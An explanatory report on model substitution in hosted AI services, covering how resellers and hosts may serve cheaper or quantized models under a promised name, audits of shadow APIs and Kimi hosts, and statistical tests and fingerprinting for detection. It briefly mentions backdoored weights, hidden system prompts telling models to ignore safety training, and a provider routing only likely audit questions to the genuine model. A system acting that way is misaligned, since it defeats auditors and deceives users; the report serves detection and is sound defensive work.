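# Can users verify that the model answering them is the model they were promised?

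## What is a user promised, and who could break the promise?

Most people who use a large AI model never run it themselves. They send text to a company's computers and get text back, along with the name of the model that supposedly wrote it. *Model substitution* means answering with a model, or a version of a model, other than the one named to the user. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a situation of unequal information, in which the provider knows what it is running but the user has to judge the claim without seeing the model or the machines.

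### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a mathematical function. Its architecture fixes the shape of the function, and training sets its *weights*, the billions of numbers in it. Running the trained model on an input is called *inference*. The model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities (this is called *sampling*), adds it to the text and runs the model again.

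*Temperature* sets how random the draw is. If token $i$ has score $\ell_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}.$$

If a model has only two candidate tokens, with scores 2 and 1, it picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time at temperature $T=1$, about 88% at $T=0.5$, and about 62% at $T=2$. Because the model picks tokens at random in this way, it will often answer the same question differently, so a user who notices a difference has learned almost nothing about whether the model has changed.

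A model's weights take up memory on expensive chips. *Quantization* saves some of that memory by storing the weights, or computing with them, at lower numerical precision. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The quantized model is a slightly different function, and OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, warns its customers that quantized models may do worse on some prompts. A *system prompt* is text that the operator of a service places before the user's message, usually hidden from the user, to tell the model how to behave.

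Two cryptographic tools will also come up often. A *hash* is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a *digital signature* for a given file or message, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) proposes that developers sign their model files. Such a signature ties a file to whoever holds the key, but it can't show that a particular server loaded the file.

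### One request, there and back

Suppose a user buys access through OpenRouter to an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights. The user's program sends a message, the name of the model and perhaps a setting such as temperature. OpenRouter then picks a host, the organization whose machines will run the model. By default, it spreads requests across the available hosts, favoring cheaper ones. A host that doesn't support one of the user's settings may still receive the request and ignore the setting. Two requests sent a minute apart under the same model name can therefore go to different companies' machines and run at different precisions without anyone breaking a rule. OpenRouter documents all of this and lets users restrict it.

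The host's server adds a system prompt if the host wants one, runs the model and sends back a reply. Many hosts copy the reply format described in OpenAI's *Create chat completion*. Besides the text, the reply contains a token count for billing, a field called "model", and an optional "system_fingerprint", a string that represents the server's configuration and lets users notice when it changes.

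The operator sets the "model" field that appears in each reply. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, a manual for a widely used program that serves models, lists one setting for the weights to load, others for precision and quantization, and a separate one for the name. The first name the operator enters there appears in every reply. An operator may have an innocent reason to set it, such as keeping the name stable when files move, but the server doesn't compute the name from the weights. A reseller that passes the reply along could also replace the name. The encrypted connection authenticates the server at the other end (here the reseller's) but provides no evidence about what runs behind it.

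Users can't reliably identify a model by asking it what it is. Cai and colleagues asked several models and their quantized copies 500 times each. At best, the answers gave the model's family and developer. Direct questions about size or quantization got a correct answer less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt telling a model that it was Meta's LLaMA made its answers about itself much less accurate.

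### Five claims in one name

What would it take for the name to be true? Cai and colleagues put the condition as an equality of probabilities. The service is honest if, for every prompt $x$ that a user might send and every answer $y$,

$$P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x),$$

where $P_{\text{spec}}$ belongs to the promised model and $P_{\text{actual}}$ to whatever is running. This is clean, but probably too strict. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest hosts choose their own default temperatures, system prompts and penalties on repeated words, mostly without documenting them. Even one model developer's own service turned out to apply such a penalty. There is then no single $P_{\text{spec}}$ to compare with, and the paper counts a host as honest if some legitimate configuration of the promised model would have produced its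 answers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, go further and leave temperature and similar settings out of their audit altogether, on the ground that a host that bills by the token gains nothing by changing them. A user who chose a temperature for a reason might not be so relaxed about it.

It helps to split the promise into separate claims, because each can fail while the others hold.

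1. *The right weights.* The server runs the weights that the developer released under that name, and not a smaller sibling, an older release, a retrained variant or another company's model. The claim covers every request. A host that diverts a fraction $\epsilon$ of requests to a substitute gives its users the mixture $Q_\epsilon = (1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon R$, where $P$ is the promised model's distribution and $R$ the substitute's, and no single reply reveals the mixing.

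2. *The stated precision.* Cai and colleagues treat undisclosed quantization as a form of substitution. The trouble is that hosts often state no precision ("unknown" is one of the levels in OpenRouter's list), and then it's unclear what they promised. *API-TAIL* counts hosts that advertise 16-bit or 8-bit floating-point weights, or nothing, as plain honest ones and sets 4-bit hosts aside for separate analysis. That is a reasonable line, but somebody had to draw it.

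3. *The stated system.* Users deal with a model wrapped in a system prompt, filters and routing rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products with identical weights. Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra filters for topics such as cybersecurity and biology, and when one of them triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model answers instead and the user gets a notice. A perfect check of the weights couldn't tell the two products apart. The host might also edit an answer after the model has finished it, a possibility that researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems list next to swapped weights and altered sampling.

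4. *The same for every user and every day.* Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that a company could alter answers for one demographic group, one political party or one person, and that outsiders would find this very hard to discover. Changes over time fall under the same claim: a model that passed a test in March may not be the one answering in June.

5. *No hidden behavior.* The weights themselves might contain a backdoor, behavior that appears only when a secret trigger is present. This claim stands apart from the other four, since a host can deliver exactly the promised file, to everyone, and the file can still be bad.

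Other writers divide the promise differently. The blogger Grace Kind asks for guarantees that the input, settings, model and output all pass through the service unaltered. *TOPLOC*, a method for checking inference, is meant to detect changes to the model, the prompt or the precision. Both lists fall within the first three claims and don't cover what the promised weights might do.

The third claim depends partly on whether and how a switch between models is disclosed. When Fable 5's filters diverted a request in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, the switch appeared in a separate log entry. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done which task. For its later Opus 5 models, Anthropic promises a notice in the conversation and a label on the reply with the name of the model that answered. That is much better for an honest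 relationship with users, but the label is also text from the server, so users still have to trust that it is accurate.

### Who could break it

The possible culprits differ in what they can touch.

| Party | Holds the weights? | Controls the hardware? | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | No | No | The choice of host, the request, the reply and the name on it |
| Host | Yes, at least a working copy | Yes, unless it rents the machines | Everything from the loaded weights to the finished reply |
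| Developer | Yes, the originals | Only where it is also the host | The weights themselves and what the name refers to |
| Insider at the host or developer | As far as the job allows | As far as the job allows | Files, server settings or code, behind the employer's back |
| Outside intruder | Only after a break-in | Only after a break-in | Whatever the break-in reaches |

Resellers have the clearest motive to break the promise, because they can answer with a cheap model and charge the advertised model's rate. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) focuses on this case, and researchers have found resold access that failed identity tests. A low price doesn't necessarily mean the model was swapped, though. In *Cheap AI Token Resellers*, Papp (2026) reports on fraudsters who offer leading models at a tenth of the usual price. The fraud he describes is in how they get their access,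 so their customers may well be using the real model.

A host can save money by running a smaller model than the one it promised. Cai and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights standing in for the version with 405 billion. Sending even one request in ten to a model that costs a fifth as much to run cuts the host's computing bill by 8%. A host may also divert requests because the promised model is overloaded, or load the wrong file by mistake. Zhang and colleagues list misconfiguration, cost control and deliberate misrepresentation as causes. These causes look alike to the user, so a test that detects a substitution doesn't show that the host meant to deceive.

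The developer is an unusual case because it decides what the model's name means. It keeps a closed model's weights secret and usually runs the model itself or through a cloud company it chooses, so outsiders have no copy to compare with. It may have policy or safety reasons to alter answers without telling users. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologized in June 2026 for a safeguard in Fable 5 that users could not see, and made it visible. Forethought worries that once a company has the means to make hidden changes, a government could pressure it to use them for other purposes.

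When an insider or intruder breaks the promise, the company that made it is also a victim. An employee might change a model's settings for private reasons. An intruder might tamper with a model file before the host downloads it, and *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* argues that attackers already exploit such weaknesses among openly shared models. Companies therefore have reasons of their own to want proof of what they are running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organization FAR.AI on a meeting about verifying AI systems, names protection against insiders as one such reason. It also quotes a commitment by Anthropic to build a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a specific set of weights.

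A safeguard against one of these parties may not protect against another. If a host signs its replies, a reseller can't edit them unnoticed, but the host can still sign replies from a substitute model.

### Who does the checking

A user who checks alone has a small budget, few answers to go on and often no genuine copy of the model for comparison. An auditor checks for many users and can spread the cost among them. For instance, Zhang and colleagues suggest a service that collects reference answers from known models in the background, so that each customer's request triggers only a short test. An auditor may also negotiate access that no customer gets. Without such an agreement, the auditor has less of an advantage. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors typically see the same fixed interface as everyone else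 and must work afterwards from its output, with no control over the prompts, the sampling or the internal logs.

The provider decides how much that interface shows. When Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025, OpenAI offered the probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens at each step, and Anthropic offered none. Several large providers had removed or restricted a related feature after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full output probabilities.

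Relying on an auditor again depends on the fourth claim, because the auditor's finding covers only the answers the auditor received and applies to other users only if the service treats them the same way. Cai and colleagues consider a provider that recognizes likely test questions and sends only those to the promised model. This provider would pass the audit while giving most customers answers from a different model.

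Users and auditors can draw on five kinds of evidence:

- *Statistical tests* compare a service's answers with answers known to come from the promised model.
- *Published weights* let anyone check the hash of the model file, and run the same input through the model again to compare results (*recomputation*).
- *Reproducible builds* let anyone start from the published source code and arrive at the same program, bit for bit, that the host claims to run.
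- *Attestation* is a statement signed by hardware about which software it loaded into a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a chip that isolates a program and its data from whoever operates the machine.
- A *proof of inference* is a cryptographic proof that a given output follows from a given input and from weights that the host has fixed in advance by publishing a *commitment*, a value that pins the weights down without revealing them.

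## How often does something other than the promised model answer?

Nobody has measured how often this happens across the whole market. A few audits cover resellers that researchers chose, one developer has tested the hosts that run its open-weight models, and some companies have described their own mistakes. The reseller audits found many mismatches but couldn't establish the cause. Where someone did find the cause, it was usually a mistake.

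### Resellers of closed models

The most detailed audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), examined *shadow APIs*. An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another. The paper defines a shadow API as a service that sells access to closed models such as GPT-5, including in regions where the developer doesn't offer them, without disclosing where it sends customers' requests. This definition excludes OpenRouter, which discloses its hosts.

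The researchers found these services by starting with the 2,113 papers from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL, that came with published code. Among them were 92 projects that called language models over the internet, and 21 of these used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the addresses of those APIs, and repeated the search with each new address until nothing new turned up. They ended with 17 services used in 187 papers, so some published results for a named model may come from a different one. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

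Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services, which they label A, E and H. All three were popular and open to the public, and all sold models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They tested eight models at each service, for a total of 24 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model sold by one service. Service E buys from more than 54 suppliers and openly labels some of its offerings as degraded or reverse-engineered. The researchers tested only those E labeled as official.

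The researchers identified the models with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was a model other than the one named. Another three (12.50%) matched the named model, but their answers were more than 1.25 times as far from its fingerprint as the official service's answers were.

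Four of the 11 mismatched endpoints matched small open-weight models: GPT-5 at A and E matched GLM-4-9B, GPT-4o mini at H matched Qwen2.5-7B, and DeepSeek-Chat at H matched Gemma 2 9B. Two endpoints that sold DeepSeek's reasoning model matched its non-reasoning counterpart, and one matched an older DeepSeek release. The other four mismatches make little sense as a way to save money, because the matched model is newer or more expensive than the one the customer asked for. For example, GPT-5 mini at H matched the full GPT-5.

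Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on six services whose models they knew. It wrongly flagged services running the promised model in 3% of tests and missed substitutions in 5%. At that rate, 24 endpoints running the promised models would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. But the 3% rate comes from only three services, and LLMmap gave at least one result on the live services that is hard to believe. It classified the GPT-5 offered by A and E as a model with 9 billion weights, yet both services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A model that small should score far lower. Either the fingerprint was wrong, or the services sent the mathematics problems to a better model than the fingerprinting questions.

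The biggest fall in quality came at endpoints that matched the right model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing exams, through Google's official service, but about 37% through the three shadow APIs. Its accuracy on a legal test fell by 40 to 43 points. LLMmap still matched all three endpoints to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though A's less closely than the others. The researchers suspect that the sellers ran the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money. That may not fully explain the fall, since DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, got 73% of the same questions right through its official service. Cut-off answers or an altered prompt might lower accuracy more. The three services' answers also each agreed with Google's on almost exactly the same share of questions, just under half, so the services may share a supplier or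 a fault.

Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint match supports the conclusion that a particular model answered, but doesn't prove it. When a service sells one model and its answers match another, they call this a "deceptive model claim", but add that it doesn't establish intent. They don't extend their results to the other 14 services. Passing the tests doesn't prove that an endpoint is authentic either, and sellers can change suppliers at any time.

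Two later audits also found mismatches. *KBF* (2026) reports that 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms gave answers inconsistent with the official ones, mostly for expensive closed models. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with factual questions that the real models get right and cheaper ones tend to miss. They flagged 7 of the 10 resellers that charged less than the official price and 2 of the 10 that charged the same or more. With so few resellers, that gap could be chance ($p = 0.07$), and Zhang and colleagues had found no link between price and loss of accuracy. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 reseller-model pairs, the result changed for seven.

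Five of the resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Wu and colleagues can't tell whether the extra tokens came from a long hidden system prompt or from padding the bill. A hidden prompt might also account for some of the flags, since *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* found that minor changes to the settings made some endpoints fail its test when they were serving the promised model.

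### Hosts of open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can run the same weights itself and publish how they should behave. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this for its Kimi models after users complained that Kimi K2 was making unreliable *tool calls*. A tool call is structured text that the model produces to trigger an action in the user's program, such as a web search. The program can act on the text only if it follows an agreed format, called a schema.

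Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, released in 2025, sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those of the official service. It checks whether the host's copy calls tools on the same requests as the official one. If $P$ is the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made, and $R$ is the share of the official service's tool calls that the host also made, the host's score is

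$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Because the model picks its tokens at random, the official service doesn't agree perfectly even with itself. Repeated official runs averaged 84% for the K2 0905 release and 76% for K2 Thinking, so Moonshot accepts hosts above 80% and 73% respectively. The verifier also counts how many of the host's tool calls follow the schema. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

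| Host or program | K2 0905: score accepted? | K2 0905: valid calls | K2 Thinking: score accepted? | K2 Thinking: valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | Reference | 100% | Reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | Yes | 100% | Yes | 100% |
| DeepInfra | Yes | 100% | Yes | 86.91% |
| NovitaAI | Yes | 100% | No (72.22%) | 96.46% |
| Chutes | Yes | 96.70% | No (68.10%) | 83.05% |
| Together | Yes | 71.96% | Yes | 84.63% |
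| vLLM | Yes | 76.00% | Yes | 87.22% |
| SGLang | Yes | 73.13% | Yes | 95.52% |
| Groq | No (69.52%) | 100% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Nebius | No (50.60%) | 84.47% | Not listed | Not listed |

In the full tables, 2 of 12 outside hosts fell below the threshold for K2 0905, and 2 of 11 did for K2 Thinking. No host failed on both models.

On K2 0905, vLLM and SGLang, two free programs for serving models, produced valid calls 76% and 73% of the time. Four commercial hosts, including Together, had rates between 72% and 73%. Given the similar rates, these hosts were probably running the right weights on similar software with the same shortcoming.

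Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, so it isn't a neutral judge. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presented the results alongside a recommendation of Moonshot's own service. The company has also published half of the test requests, so a host could tune its system to them. The tables are now old, as Moonshot has released Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro since then, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026).

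An honest host can do far worse than any in the table. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes loading the published K2 0905 weights into vLLM and running Moonshot's verifier on them. The engineer's copy made 218 valid tool calls on the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,286 for the official service.

The engineer traced most of the failures to the *chat template*, a script supplied with the model that turns a conversation into the string of text the model reads. This string should end with a marker that opens the model's turn. For security, vLLM passes a template only the options that the template explicitly declares, and Kimi's template hadn't declared the one that adds the marker. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also turned empty messages into lists, and the template pasted the lists' programming notation into the prompt.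 Finally, when an earlier tool call in the conversation had an unusual label, the model sometimes imitated the label, and vLLM discarded an otherwise valid call.

After Moonshot corrected the template, the engineer's copy made 1,325 tool calls, of which 1,007 were valid, and its score of 83.57% cleared Moonshot's threshold. In some of the remaining failures, the model called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's own service prevents this with a component it calls the "Enforcer", which limits the model to the offered tools, and vLLM had nothing equivalent. The engineer's copy had the right weights throughout, but part of the official service's performance came from software that isn't included with the weights.

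Users reported strange benchmark scores for Moonshot AI's K2 Thinking, and Moonshot found that wrong sampling settings explained a significant portion of them. It made its own service enforce the right settings, but still found widespread differences between official and outside services. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduced a broader test in 2026, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside the Kimi K2.6 model. The verifier checks the settings first, then runs tests that each target a likely fault. AIME 2025, for instance, requires very long answers, which expose memory bugs and damage from quantization that short tests miss. Moonshot's service scores 98.4% on it. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, which is more computing than most users could devote to checking a supplier. Moonshot promised a public leaderboard, but the announcement gave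 scores only for its own service.

Hosts of other open-weight models differ by similar amounts. *Token Arena* (2026) found a 9.5-point spread in AIME 2025 scores across 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Undisclosed quantization might be responsible, but ordinary serving software can have as large an effect. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that accuracy often shifted by several points between programs serving the same model. In one case, a small Llama model scored ten points below the reference on school mathematics problems. *DiFR* (2025) also found large differences among public hosts of that Llama model, and interprets them as evidence of a different setup, not necessarily a worse one.

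### A developer's own service

A developer that serves its own closed model has the right weights and knows how to run them, but its service can still go wrong. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers, and the company eventually found three bugs. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), and 16% in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Another corrupted the model's output, and the third was in a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chips. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, so it had many places to look for the causes. It didn't report finding them all until 12 September,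 according to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025).

In its postmortem, Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its users have no way to check this.

Users can also notice a real change caused by the product around the model rather than by its weights or servers. Complaints about Anthropic's Claude Code went on for six weeks in spring 2026, though the weights stayed the same throughout. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company had made three changes to the product, one of them to the model's reasoning effort. Each change reached different users at different times, so their complaints didn't match.

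### Fraud, cost-cutting or error?

The best candidate for fraud is GPT-4o mini at service H. H charged 9% more than OpenAI, and its answers matched those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is cheap to run. A second test, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed to audit hosts of open-weight models, also distinguished H's answers from the official ones. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 3.33% on AIME 2025, against 14.44% for the real GPT-4o mini. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two models scored less than two points apart, so a customer with science questions might not have noticed the switch. Even in this case, an outsider can't tell whether H or one of its suppliers made the switch.

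Undisclosed cost-cutting is harder to confirm. The two endpoints sold as DeepSeek's reasoning model that apparently delivered the non-reasoning one may have been cutting costs, or may just have had a wrong setting. DeepSeek charges the same price per token for both models, so the saving isn't obvious. Undisclosed quantization would also count as cost-cutting, but none of these audits could separate it from other differences in setup.

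Errors are much better documented than deliberate swaps, partly because an engineer with access to the server can trace a fault and has little reason to hide it, while a seller who swaps models on purpose won't publish an account of it. The documented cases are therefore a poor guide to how common each cause is.

The audits don't give a rate for the whole market either. They flagged 11 of 24 endpoints, 7 of 28 endpoints and 9 of 20 resellers, but Zhang and colleagues picked popular services, and Wu and colleagues mostly picked ones that accept credit cards or PayPal and small deposits. None of the counts is weighted by each service's traffic. They also don't measure the share of requests that go to the wrong model, which is what a user would want to know, and a service that diverts one request in twenty could easily pass an audit. The only per-request figures among these cases, the 0.8% and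 16% for Sonnet 4, come from the company that ran the servers.

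## Can a user tell from the answers alone?

Users can't verify a model by asking it what it is, even when everyone involved is honest. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports that many of the models it tested gave the wrong answer. SOLAR-10.7B answered that it was GPT-3, OpenChat 3.5 that it was ChatGPT, and Qwen2-7B that it came from DeepMind. This usually happens because developers train new models on text generated by older ones, mostly OpenAI's, and that text includes the older models' names. Only one model in the study, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gave its exact version. An operator can also write any name into the system prompt, so neither a right nor a wrong answer shows whether the promised model is running.

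The answers carry statistical evidence of which model gave them, because different models give the same answers with different frequencies. An auditor who asks enough questions can compare those frequencies.

### How many questions does it take?

Suppose the promised model, asked for a random number between 1 and 10, answers "7" 40% of the time, and a cheaper substitute does so 30% of the time. An auditor asks a service this question $n$ times and counts the sevens. The *null hypothesis* is that the service runs the promised model, in which case the share should be close to 40%. The auditor has to choose two error rates. The *significance level* is the chance of flagging an honest service, here 5%. The *power* is the chance of flagging the substitute, here 90%. If $p_0$ is the promised model's rate and $p_1$ the rate at the service, the auditor needs about

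$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.28\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

questions, where 1.96 and 1.28 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 90%. With rates of 40% and 30%, that is about 240.

Now suppose the host diverts only a tenth of its requests to the substitute. The share of sevens falls to $0.9 \times 40\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 39\%$. The gap is ten times smaller, and because the formula squares it, the auditor needs about 25,000 questions. In general, diverting a fraction $\epsilon$ of requests multiplies the number of questions by roughly $1/\epsilon^2$. This figure and the earlier one for full diversion assume that the auditor knows the 40% exactly. An auditor who has to estimate it by asking a genuine copy equally often needs about 480 answers from each side if the host diverts every request, and 50,000 if it diverts a tenth.

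Collecting the answers is cheap. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, collected 326,047 one-word answers from 165 models for $34.44, and at that average price 25,000 answers cost less than $3. The larger problem is that a test sensitive enough to detect a one-point shift also detects harmless changes. If the model chooses between "7" and one other answer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 also takes the share of "7" from 40% to 39%. The auditor can't tell that harmless change from a host that swaps the model on one request in ten.

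Real models often differ by much more than ten points. When Bruckner asked four models 30 times each for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, while GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57. A user could tell most of these models apart with a handful of questions.

### Comparing whole answers

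Most real answers are longer than one word, and an auditor will rarely see the same long answer twice, so counting identical answers doesn't work. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, dealt with this by measuring how similar answers are. Let $P$ be the promised model's distribution of answers and $Q$ the service's. The null hypothesis is that the two are equal on the prompts that the auditor has chosen. The auditor collects answers from both sides and estimates the *maximum mean discrepancy*,

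$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from the promised model, $z$ and $z'$ are two from the service, all four answer the same prompt, and $k$ measures how alike two answers are. Gao and colleagues let $k$ count the positions at which both answers have the same token, or the same character if the service returns only text. In words, the formula adds the typical likeness of two answers from the promised model to that of two answers from the service, then subtracts twice the likeness of one answer from each. If both sides run the same model, the result is zero apart from chance.

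In the example with the sevens, if only one other answer is possible, two answers from the promised model agree with probability 0.52, two from the substitute with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.54. The discrepancy is $0.52 + 0.58 - 2(0.54) = 0.02$. It is proportional to the square of the fraction of requests diverted, so it drops to 0.0002 if the host diverts only a tenth of them.

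To judge whether an estimated discrepancy is too large to be due to chance, the auditor can pool the two sets of answers, then repeatedly split them at random and recompute the discrepancy. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value at least as large as the real one, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

Gao and colleagues first tried this on cases where they knew which model was answering, using 25 prompts that asked for a continuation of a Wikipedia passage. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that makes text traceable). It nearly always separated unrelated models but did worse within the Llama family. It told the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 from the 70-billion one only 75% of the time, and a small model from the same family is what a host would use to save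 money.

They then audited 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. To be fair to the hosts, they flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those produced by Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, including all of Perplexity's. The answers from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those produced by Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

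Perplexity may still have run the promised model. Its answers were less varied than the real weights would give, but a server that ignored the requested temperature could produce the same effect. Liang co-founded Together AI, an audited company whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no audited company saw the work before publication.

### One answer per prompt

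Asking the same question ten times makes for odd traffic and uses up the budget on few prompts. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ask each question only once. The auditor needs a genuine copy of the model and generates 100 answers to each prompt with it. The auditor then scores every answer, including the one from the service, by how far down the genuine model's list of likely next tokens each of its tokens stood. (The score is the average logarithm of that rank.) The quantity of interest is where the service's answer falls among the 100. For prompt $i$, with $m$ local answers,

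$$r_i = \frac{(\text{local answers with a lower score}) + U_i \times (\text{local answers with an equal score})}{m},$$

where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw, as likely to land near the bottom as near the top, and over many prompts the values of $r_i$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute tends to bunch them. The test sorts the $n$ values and adds up their squared distances from an even spread,

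$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^{2} + \frac{1}{12n},$$

where $r_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest value, and flags the service if $W$ is too large to be chance.

Zhu and colleagues compared the rank test with Gao and colleagues' test on Gemma-2-9b-it, a small open-weight model from Google, using a 4-bit copy as the substitute and 100 requests per audit. They averaged each test's power over every possible share of diverted requests, from none to all. The rank test scored 0.392 and Gao and colleagues' test 0.214. On programming questions, the rank test scored 0.136 and Gao and colleagues' test 0.170. Against an 8-bit copy, both scored below 0.05, so they flagged the substitute no more often than they would flag a service running the promised model. Hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety training were much easier to catch. Zhu and colleagues tried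 three such prompts on each of two models, and the rank test scored above 0.85 every time.

Zhu and colleagues also found a case where one test was misleading. At Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, the similarity test flagged Mistral 7B every time, while the rank test flagged it in 19% of trials. The results differed because a missing space at the start of each answer moved every character by one position. When they restored the space, the similarity test flagged the model only 21% of the time.

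### What counts as an honest answer?

The missing space is one example of a broader problem. Honest hosts choose their own settings, but both tests compare the service with a copy that uses the auditor's settings. *API-TAIL* widens the null hypothesis to cover 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of each model. When its developers recalibrated versions of the two older tests to the same standard, neither had any power to detect a host that swapped the model on 10% of 200 requests.

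Their own test relies on a difference between settings and substitutes. A changed setting makes all the answers a little more or less surprising to the promised model. A substitute makes a few answers very surprising and leaves the rest alone. For an answer of $L$ tokens, let $s_t$ be the surprise at token $t$ (minus the logarithm of its probability under the promised model), and let $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ be the mean and variance that this surprise should have at temperature $T$. The answer's score is

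$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L} (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L} \sigma_t^2}}.$$

The auditor picks the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch come closest to cancelling out, which corrects for most of the effect of the host's settings. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than an honest configuration would produce. That limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request. Because single answers can reveal a substitute model in this test, the auditor can detect that a tenth of the requests went to one without sending 25,000 requests.

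The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When the host swapped the model on 10% of 200 requests, the test caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics processor. The hardest substitute to detect was Qwen3.6-27B standing in for its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. On ordinary requests, the test caught a 25% swap 98% of the time when the answers came from one outside host, but 7% of the time when they came from the developer's own platform. The model was the same in both cases, so some of what the test detected at the outside host was probably that host's settings rather than the older weights. The test also passed all three 4-bit endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B almost every time, so a user who cares about numerical precision would have to check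 it some other way.

### Fingerprints

The tests so far check whether the service runs model X. *Fingerprinting*, the method behind the audit of shadow APIs, is used instead to find which known model fits best. To build LLMmap, Pasquini and colleagues searched about 50 candidate questions for a small set that worked well together, and settled on eight. These include questions about the model's origin, requests that a model should refuse, and sentences that mix languages. Even false answers help, since a model that wrongly calls itself GPT-4 tends to do so consistently. A small neural network, trained on answers given under many system prompts and temperatures, matches the eight replies to a known model. It picked the right one of 42 model versions more than 95% of the time.

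A tool that identifies a model despite changes in system prompt or temperature will also tend to miss quantization. A tool with a fixed list of models also has to pick one from the list, even if the real model isn't on it. Pasquini and colleagues built a second version that can accept new models without retraining and may recognize that a model is unfamiliar.
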